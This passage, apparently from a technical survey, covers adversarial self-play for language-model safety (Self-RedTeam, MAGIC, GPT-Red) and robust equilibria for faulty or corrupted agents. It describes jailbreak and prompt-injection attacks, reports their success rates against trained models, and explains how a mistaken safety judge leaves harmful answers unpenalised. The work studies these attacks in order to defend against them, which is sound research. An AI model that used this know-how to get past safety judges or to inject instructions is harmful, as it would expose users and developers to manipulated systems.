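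The safety theorem concerns a simpler game. The attacker's policy π_A produces a prompt x, the defender's policy π_D produces an answer y, and a reward model gives the pair a score r(x, y). An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score V(π_A, π_D) and the attacker tries to lower it. Theorem 1 states that if (π_A\*, π_D\*) is a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe.

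The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt x₀ unsafely, for a score of −1.
2. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so V(π_A\*, π_D\*) ≤ −1.
3. A refusal never scores below 0, so a defender that refused everything would average at least 0 against the same attacker.
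4. The defender could therefore gain at least 1 by switching to that policy, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

This is the earlier minimax bound, applied to a game whose value is at least 0 because refusing everything secures that much.

### Safe on average or safe every time

The minimax bound concerns expected scores, but the theorem concerns individual answers. The two agree if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models, however, usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different answers. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that the theorem ensures safety only on average for such a defender.

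Suppose a share p of the answers to some prompt are unsafe and score −1, and the rest score 1. The average is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p,

which is at least 0 as long as p is no more than 1/2. Half of the answers can be unsafe without violating the bound.

This can happen at an exact equilibrium. Suppose the attacker has only two prompts. The best answer to the first is a refusal, which scores 0. The second has a safe answer that scores 1 and an unsafe answer that scores −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses it. The defender would choose between the two answers to the second prompt by tossing a coin. The attacker gains nothing by switching prompts, because both give an average score of 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its reply to a prompt that never comes.

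Wen and colleagues' system, MAGIC, avoids this problem with a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender's reply must be a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the example, the defender would have to answer the second prompt safely every time. Wen and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium, every answer the defender gives with positive probability is safe. They assume that each prompt has a highest-scoring answer and at least one answer, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. A best response puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, which must therefore also score at least 0.

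This proof does not involve the attacker. It shows, in effect, that a defender which gives a top-scoring answer to every possible prompt never gives an answer with a negative score. This conclusion is stronger than Liu and colleagues', but most of the extra strength comes from the definition of equilibrium. To reach that equilibrium, training would have to produce a top-scoring answer even to prompts that never appear in it.

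A model that samples from its full range of outputs also gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it can't meet the condition exactly. But if the defender meets an approximate version, with an average score on every prompt within ε of the best possible, at most a fraction ε of its answers to any prompt are unsafe, because each unsafe answer scores at least 1 less than a refusal.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact equilibrium of this kind is generally intractable for large language models. MAGIC approximates it by alternately updating two separate models, keeping one frozen while the other trains.

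### The scores used in training

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards differ from those in the theorem. Let h be the number of points for the harmfulness of the answer and f the number for refusing or not refusing correctly. Leaving aside the extra terms discussed below, the defender receives:

| Judge's label for the prompt | Refusal | Safe answer without refusing | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
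| Harmless | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

The theorem requires every safe answer to score above zero and every unsafe answer to score below zero. This holds if h is larger than f. If f is larger, the proof fails, because refusing a harmless request scores below zero and an unsafe answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores above zero.

When h is larger than f, these rewards largely resolve Wen and colleagues' objection. The best reply to any prompt scores h + f, so if the defender can always find such a reply, the value of the game is h + f. An equilibrium defender must then average h + f on every prompt. Since no reply scores higher, every reply it gives must score h + f, which rules out unsafe ones.

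A small Nash gap also limits how often the model gives unsafe answers here. An unsafe answer scores at least 2h less than the best one, so with a gap of δ, at most a share δ/(2h) of the answers to any prompt can be unsafe. With h = 1 and a gap of 0.2, that is up to 10 per cent. But to measure the gap, a team would have to find the best possible attack, as with KataGo.

### Testing the premises

Liu and colleagues write in an appendix that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. They note that the share of harmless answers settled near 100 per cent during training. That rate applies only to the attacker used in training, but at an equilibrium no other attacker could do better. The attacker and defender also share one set of weights, so each update changes both policies. None of the convergence theorems described earlier covers this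 kind of training. The training stopped after 200 steps and took a few hours on four GPUs.

The theorem also defines safety by the judge's scores. If the judge scores a harmful answer as safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender isn't penalized for giving it, so more training can't correct the error.

Liu and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that their gains don't depend on one judge. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with a second judge and scored it with the first. It did better on 8 of 11 measures than the version trained with the first judge. Safety also improved on tests that used other judges or fixed labels. This is good evidence that the average improvement is real, but the theorem applies only if the judge is right about every answer the defender might give.

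The measured level of safety seems to vary with the judge. Liu and colleagues report that, after training, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 17.9 per cent of the adversarial prompts in the WildGuardTest benchmark. Wen and colleagues tested the released model with a different judge and found 25.5 per cent. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gap.

The proof's second step holds only if the attacker can always send x₀. But Self-RedTeam's attacker has to rewrite the request it receives, and training penalises it for moving far from the original language model. It also sends only one prompt per game, which excludes attacks that develop over a conversation.

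Finally, training adds rewards that aren't zero-sum. Both roles earn points for following the required format, and the attacker earns points for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless. These added rewards can hide a weakness in the defender. Suppose a prompt would earn the attacker 2 more points against the defender than its usual prompts do, but 3 fewer points from the added rewards. The attacker won't send this prompt, so an equilibrium can leave the defender unsafe against a real attacker, who doesn't receive the added rewards and has no such reason to avoid it.

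Liu and colleagues respond by treating the added terms as limits on each role's policies. Both roles must follow their formats. The attacker must also remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The remaining payoff is zero-sum, and the guarantee covers only attackers within the limits. Training penalises violations instead of forbidding them, but large enough penalties bring the solution close to that of the restricted game.

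According to the paper, Theorem 1 applies unchanged to the restricted game, but its proof needs to be changed because it compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new limits forbid. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely, provided that the permitted policies include one that does this without ever making a mistake.

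### Attacks that still succeed

At an equilibrium of the idealised game with an accurate judge, no prompt would produce an unsafe answer. Liu and colleagues tested their models against three automated attackers that adapt to the target model. PAIR and AutoDAN try to succeed with a single prompt, while X-Teaming uses several turns of conversation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after Self-RedTeam training.

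| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

Training helped in every case, but no attack success rate came close to zero. The single-prompt results are the most relevant to the theorem, because the game does not include conversations of several turns. Unless the judges in these tests were wrong about every attack they counted as successful, the trained defenders are not at an equilibrium of a game in which the attacker can send any prompt.

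The X-Teaming test covered 50 harmful behaviours, with ten attack plans for each. The 7B model's improvement from 88 to 80 per cent is therefore a difference of four behaviours, which could easily be chance. The 3B model improved by thirteen behaviours, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

Wen and colleagues ran their own X-Teaming test on the 7B model, with ten attempts at each behaviour. At least one attempt succeeded for 94.9 per cent of behaviours against the original model, 89.9 per cent after Self-RedTeam and 85.4 per cent after MAGIC. The share of individual attempts that succeeded was 50.7 per cent against the original model, 50.4 per cent after Self-RedTeam and 43.0 per cent after MAGIC, so by that measure Self-RedTeam made almost no difference.

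Wen and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training. The attacker improved at first, but further gains became harder, which Wen and colleagues interpret as the game settling into an equilibrium. But five other attack methods still succeeded against the MAGIC-trained 7B model in 11 to 55 per cent of cases, so better attacks still existed when MAGIC's attacker stopped finding them.

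### Is an adapting attacker better than a fixed one?

Self-play could still be worthwhile without an equilibrium if it produces safer models than ordinary training on a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods, adding the same training on ordinary conversations to both. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak data set that led to a harmful answer. The last column shows on how many of nine measures of harmful-request handling self-play did strictly better.

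| Model | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Self-play better on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 7 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 2 of 9 |

Self-play beat fixed attacks on these prompts for every model. Its advantage was less consistent on other tests, where fixed attacks did better on most measures for the 7B and Llama models, usually by a small margin. WildJailbreak also supplied the requests that the attacker rewrote in training, so testing on it may favour self-play.

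MAGIC's results suggest that training against an adapting attacker has a different benefit, making the defender less likely to refuse harmless requests. When Wen and colleagues kept the attacker frozen, the 7B defender complied with only 81 per cent of harmless requests on one test, compared with 94.5 per cent for full MAGIC, where the attacker also learned. But the adapting attacker did not make the defender harder to attack in this comparison. The defender gave harmful answers to 19.8 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts under full MAGIC, and to 12.7 per cent when trained with the frozen attacker.

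### GPT-Red and a population of defenders

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe self-play at OpenAI on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*. They trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, with roughly as much computation as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that try to make a model act against the wishes of its user or developer. These instructions may be in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working.

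In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. This gave the attacker an incentive to probe for each defender's particular weaknesses. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked against one often failed against others. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam's attacker also used a narrow range of attacks when trained against a fixed defender. One tactic made up 86 per cent of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent.

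Varied attacks are more useful for training, because a defender trained against only one kind may have no protection against the others. In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster on unfamiliar tests and ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one set of tests, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held back entire data sets and all coding tasks. During training, the model came to resist more than 50 per cent of attacks on these held-out tests, and 89 per cent on its best test. On a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6. The model also resisted all the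 attacks that people had written for that competition.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a failure rate of 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000 attempts, against GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes a message to the model instead of planting text for it to find. At that rate, an attacker who could make 2,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low average failure rate makes attacks harder, but it is weaker than the guarantee in Theorem 1, which covers every prompt.

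Wallace and colleagues don't claim that training reached an equilibrium, and write that robustness is "far from solved". Their game also usually isn't zero-sum. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. If the defender resists but fails at the task, neither earns its reward. An equilibrium of such a game wouldn't have the minimax guarantee.

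GPT-Red also didn't train against GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained it against defenders up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6. It can revise an attack after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds, but a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. In Go, defences that held against earlier attackers failed when researchers trained new ones. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers, other safeguards and live monitoring.

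## Which stronger guarantees cover agents that fail or deviate?

The minimax bound covers opponents whose objective is to make an agent fail, like those the language models faced in the previous section. A warehouse robot is more likely to meet a partner that has broken down, and a trading program may meet two rivals that have the same owner and could act together. An ordinary Nash equilibrium does not protect an agent in either case, so researchers have proposed stronger concepts.

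The baseline for these guarantees is the security-level policy, which maximises an agent's worst-case payoff. To find it, the agent treats everyone else as a single opponent trying to minimise the agent's payoff. It can compute the policy with a linear programme in a one-shot game and with Shapley's operator in a Markov game. Such a policy exists in every finite game. The agent doesn't need to know what the others want, because the security level depends only on how the agent values its own payoffs (Neyman, 2026, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*).

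A security-level policy can give up a lot of reward when nothing goes wrong. For example, the five robots share a reward of 10 if all of them lift a crate, and otherwise 1 for each robot that collects an item. Collecting adds 1 even if the other four do nothing, so it is each robot's security-level policy. If all five collect, they earn 5 instead of the 10 they would get for lifting the crate.

### Coalitions and arbitrary faults

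Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, defined an equilibrium that covers coalitions and faults together. A joint policy π is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium if it meets these conditions:

- **Resilience:** if any group of up to k agents changes policies together, no member of the group gains.
- **Immunity:** if any group of up to t agents does anything at all, no agent outside the group loses.
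- **Both at once:** resilience still holds while up to t other agents misbehave.

A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0. Immunity extends the safety interpretation given earlier in this report to several deviating agents.

Many games have no such equilibrium. In the three-player majority game, any two players can name each other and get 1/2 each. An equilibrium with k = 2 would therefore have to give every player at least 1/2, but the payoffs add up to zero. The five-robot example fails the immunity condition. At any equilibrium, a robot contributes at least as much as it would by collecting, and collecting always earns the team 1 more than doing nothing, so a robot that breaks down and does nothing always leaves the others worse off.

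Abraham and colleagues showed that these equilibria do exist for some tasks in cryptography, such as computing a joint result from private inputs, if the players would rather learn the result than not. In other games, a trusted mediator who tells each player what to do can also make them possible. If there are more than 3(k + t) players, private messages among the players can replace the mediator. Seven players are therefore enough to protect against one faulty player and players who deviate only individually (k = t = 1).

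### Corrupted teammates

Since immunity is often impossible, other concepts require only the best result that the agents can get despite the fault. In *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) let an attacker take over any group of up to k out of n agents at deployment, without the other agents knowing which ones. They define an adversarially robust Nash equilibrium that accounts for this and prove that it exists in general-sum Markov games. Because it exists even in games where immunity is impossible, it can't guarantee that corrupted agents do no harm.

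Nika and colleagues also give a method that provably converges under standard assumptions, but it requires a model of the game. For larger problems, they propose Adversarially Robust Training, in which agents learn independently by gradient steps. Nika and colleagues report that this training made agents more resilient in cooperative and partly competitive tasks.

In the robot example, this protection can halve the team's reward. If one robot may be broken, lifting earns 0 in the worst case and collecting earns 4, so a team that prepares for the worst case collects. When all five robots work, that team earns 5 instead of the 10 it would earn by lifting. If the chance of a broken robot is q, lifting earns 10(1 − q) on average and collecting earns 5 − q. Lifting is better when q is below 5/9, so always preparing for a fault is too cautious unless faults are very common.

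Robots that meet repeatedly can do better by watching for the fault. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) give each agent a hidden type, loyal or hostile, at the start of an episode. (In computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that can fail in any way, including the most harmful.) Each loyal agent updates its belief about the others' types as it observes them, and chooses the best action given that belief, assuming that hostile agents behave in the most harmful way.

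Suppose the robots play 20 rounds, and everyone takes a failed lift as proof that a robot is broken:

| Team's rule | Total if all work | Total if one is broken throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Always lift | 200 | 0 |
| Always collect | 100 | 80 |
| Lift until a lift fails, then collect | 200 | 76 |

Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists if the game is finite and the agents' policies are stationary, though the agents may have to randomise. Over time, these agents, which update their beliefs, do at least as well against a worst-case adversary as agents that never do. That argument relies on the beliefs becoming accurate, but a hostile agent that behaves perfectly until a decisive moment gives the others little to learn from.

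Li and colleagues' training method updates the adversary quickly and the defenders slowly, like the two-speed method for zero-sum games. It converges with probability one under technical assumptions, but they leave open whether one can prove global convergence in finite time without restrictive conditions.

In the main experiment, each team was trained and frozen before an adversary learned to control one of its members. This is a demanding test, broadly similar to the attacks on KataGo. In a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle, the team's reward under attack was close to the highest possible and matched that of a team told which member was hostile. Without an attack, the team did about as well as one trained by a standard cooperative method. All the attacks controlled a single agent for a whole episode.

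### Training with faults that come and go

A robot may also jam for a moment and recover. The rule in the table would then give up lifting for good after one glitch. MARTA, a method from Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, trains teams for such faults by causing them. It adds two learners:

1. A Switcher looks at the current state and decides whether an agent should malfunction, and which one.
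2. An Adversary chooses the faulty agent's action, either at random or to do the most damage.
3. The other agents learn to respond.

The Switcher receives a penalty c for every fault, so it reserves faults for the states where they do the most harm. In a traffic simulation, it concentrated them at junctions and at the points where cars enter or leave. If c is near zero, the Switcher can cause faults everywhere, which tends to make the team overcautious. Developers who find c hard to choose can instead limit the number of faults.

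Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a unique minimax value under standard assumptions. Their learning rule converges to this value if the agents store values in a table, and a version with linear function approximation converges to a fixed point near the minimax value. They state that these guarantees don't extend to deep networks, which their experiments use.

In experiments with injected faults, adding MARTA to QMIX, a common method for training teams, raised the average final reward by 11 per cent in the traffic task, 21 per cent in a pursuit task and 45 per cent in foraging. In StarCraft, the reward rose by 115 per cent with three units but only 9 per cent with eight, probably because a larger team can better absorb the loss of one member. Each average covers only three training runs. MARTA did about as well as Li and colleagues' method when one fixed agent was faulty, and better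 in all four environments when the fault moved between agents.

### Errors in the model of the game

Sometimes every agent follows its policy and the designers' model is wrong. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, took up this problem in 2020 after reports that racing cars trained in simulation did badly on real tracks. They give each agent a set of possible rewards and transition probabilities. At a robust Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to the others' policies under the least favourable model in its set:

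πᵢ\* ∈ arg max min Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*; model), with the minimum over all models in the set.

The least favourable model may differ from one agent to the next. Such an equilibrium exists if the game has finitely many states and actions and the sets are closed and bounded. The convergence conditions for the paper's Q-learning method are restrictive and modelled mainly on those for Nash Q-learning. The method must also solve for an equilibrium at every update. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built a policy-gradient method, which in several simulated tasks outperformed methods that ignore the uncertainty.

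This kind of robustness can add no protection beyond that of an ordinary equilibrium. If every reward could be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction, the worst case subtracts 0.02 from every entry. This changes nobody's incentives, so the robust equilibria are exactly the ordinary ones. In the earlier game with an equilibrium at top-left, the row player would still choose top and could still lose 12 if the column player made a mistake. The concept changes behaviour only when some rewards are less certain than others. For example, if the row player's reward at top-left could be anywhere from −1 to 5 while its rewards in the bottom row were certain, the row player would switch to bottom.

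In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) study errors in what agents observe. They give each agent an adversary that can show it a false state from a permitted set instead of the true one. They prove that a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every agent and every adversary does its best from every state, does not always exist.

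For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for turning left in state L or right in state R, and its adversary chooses which state the agent sees. Always turning left earns 1 in state L whatever the adversary displays, and it is the only policy that guarantees that reward. In state R, the only such policy is always turning right, so no policy guarantees the reward in both states.

Han and colleagues replace the equilibrium with a robust agent policy, which maximises the worst-case payoff averaged over starting states. Such a policy always exists in finite games. In the example, if both states are equally likely, the best the agent can do is ignore the display and earn 1/2 on average. If nobody tampered with the display, the agent would earn 1 by trusting it.

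Neyman studies errors in how patient the agents are. An agent's time preference is a list of weights, one for each successive payoff. The weights never increase, and they add up to 1. The distance between two lists is the largest difference between their weights for the same step. By this measure, averaging over 100 steps and discounting by 1 per cent a step are less than 0.007 apart.

In every finite game and for every ε > 0, an agent can choose a policy that changes continuously with its time preference and comes within ε of its security level for all nearby preferences. Neyman proves a weaker result for Nash equilibria. In a finite two-player game, a finite number of joint policies is enough to provide an ε-equilibrium for every combination of preferences, and each works for a whole neighbourhood, but the agents may have to jump from one joint policy to another between neighbourhoods.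 Mixing two nearly optimal security-level policies gives another nearly optimal policy, whereas mixing two equilibria may not give an equilibrium. With three or more players, it is still unknown whether the underlying long-run equilibria exist.

These policies may also need to remember the history of play. In the Big Match, one player predicts each round whether the other will choose 0 or 1 and scores a point when right. The first time it predicts 1, that round's score repeats in every later round. The predicting player can't achieve its best long-run guarantee with a policy based only on the current state and the time.

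### Noisy responses and caution

Gonzales and colleagues' risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium changes how agents respond to one another, which protects each agent against moderate changes in the others' behaviour and against payoff errors.

One change makes responses noisy. In the standard version, as Gonzales and colleagues describe it, an agent follows the same rule as Hussain and colleagues' exploring agents, with a precision λ equal to one over their exploration rate. The higher λ is, the closer the agent comes to an exact best response. The other change makes agents cautious. An agent values its policy πᵢ at

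Cᵢ(π) = −(1/τ) ln E[ exp(−τ uᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ],

where uᵢ is its payoff and the average is over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. With τ near zero this is the ordinary expected payoff, and with large τ it approaches the worst case. A choice that pays 2 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise is worth 0.8 on average, but about −7.7 with τ = 1.

At the equilibrium, each agent's policy maximises Cᵢ plus 1/λ times its entropy, given the others' policies. This is equivalent to playing against an adversary that shifts the others' action probabilities to hurt the agent, with a penalty that grows as those probabilities move away from equilibrium. The adversary can't use an action whose equilibrium probability is zero, so the agent's caution depends on the noise in the others' policies, which gives every action some probability.

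Here is how the row player fares in the game with an equilibrium at top-left if both players follow each concept:

| Concept | Row player's chance of top | Its payoff if nobody deviates | Its payoff if the column player always plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 100% | 2 | −10 |
| Noise only (λ = 10) | 84% | 0.14 | −8.4 |
| Noise and caution (λ = 10, τ = 1) | 38% | 0.76 | −3.8 |
| Security level | 0% | 0 | 0 |

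With noise only, the column player plays right 15 per cent of the time, because the mistake lowers its payoff only a little. A cautious row player plays bottom more often. The mistake then lowers the column player's payoff more, and the column player makes it only 0.2 per cent of the time. Caution here gives the row player a higher payoff than noise alone does, even when nobody deviates.

### When a tiny payoff error moves the equilibrium

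Gonzales and colleagues motivate their concept with a game in which two agents receive 1 each if both choose the first option, α each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Common rules for picking an equilibrium select the first option if α is just below 1 and the second if it is just above. An arbitrarily small error can therefore reverse both agents' policies.

A rule that always picked the first option would avoid the jump in this game, because both equilibria exist for every positive α. No selection rule can prevent the jump in the top-left game, which has only one equilibrium before the payoff error and only one after it.

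Gonzales and colleagues prove that, for the new concept, if the estimated payoffs change by at most d, the policies change by at most (c/μ)d. Here c is a constant, and μ measures how strongly the noise and caution terms shape the agents' choices.

The result relies on the equilibrium being unique, which requires enough noise and caution and can reduce payoffs. In the driving game, left and right are interchangeable, so a unique equilibrium must treat them alike. Each driver then picks a side by coin toss and earns 5 on average instead of 10.

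Enough noise and caution also make the equilibrium feasible to compute with no-regret learning. The paper's algorithm computes an equilibrium at each state it visits and estimates payoffs as a weighted sum of given features. Over K episodes, an agent's average possible gain from deviating, measured in payoffs adjusted for caution, shrinks at a rate of 1/√K until it reaches a floor set by approximation errors.

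### Self-play and cross-play scores

Gonzales and colleagues compared their agents with agents that compute Nash equilibria and with agents that are noisy but not cautious. (In the formula above a higher τ means more caution, but the paper's experiments label the most cautious agents with the lowest τ.)

In a Stag Hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, the least cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 per team in self-play, while the most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. When a partner sometimes repeated a fixed action instead of following its policy, the cautious agents kept a much larger share of their reward. But a stag-hunting team that keeps more than a third of its reward still earns more than a hare-hunting team that keeps all of its reward.

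The evidence from Overcooked, the shared-kitchen game, is better because all the cautious agents did at least as well in self-play as the Nash agents. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30 per cent of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their reward, while the Nash agents, the merely noisy agents and the least cautious agents kept less than 40 per cent.

The researchers also paired agents trained by different algorithms. The cautious agent earned at least as much as its Nash partner in nearly every pairing, and two to three times as much at moderate levels of caution. The merely noisy agent did no better than the Nash agent, which suggests that the advantage comes from caution. However, these results only compare the partners' rewards, so the team could still have delivered few soups. Deliveries earn a team reward, so the gap between partners probably came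 from the points for intermediate steps such as loading a pot.

### The concepts compared

| Concept | Protects against | Exists | Computation | Possible loss when nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-level policy | Anything the others do | In every finite game | Linear programme for a one-shot game, but the others' joint actions multiply quickly | All gains from cooperation |
| (k,t)-robust equilibrium | Coalitions of up to k and faults in up to t agents | In some games only | Must rule out every coalition and fault | A better equilibrium may not qualify |
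| Adversarially robust Nash equilibrium | Up to k corrupted agents | In general-sum Markov games | Proven method needs a model of the game | Half the reward for the five robots, if k = 1 |
| Bayesian equilibrium with hostile types | Unknown hostile teammates; one per episode in tests | In finite games | Two-speed training, with convergence under technical assumptions | Little in tests |
| MARTA | Temporary or lasting malfunctions | Unique value under standard assumptions | Adds two learners; no proof for deep networks | Depends on the cost or budget for faults |
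| Robust Nash equilibrium | Errors in rewards and transitions | In finite games with closed, bounded uncertainty | An equilibrium at every Q-learning update | None if all rewards are equally uncertain |
| Robust agent policy | False observations | In finite games | Training against adversaries, one per agent | Half the reward in the left-right example |
| Robust ε-equilibrium | Errors in time preferences | In finite two-player games; open for more | May need the whole history of play | A better equilibrium may not qualify |
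| Risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium | Moderate changes in others' behaviour; payoff errors | Unique with enough noise and caution | No-regret learning, with enough noise and caution | Half the reward in the driving game |
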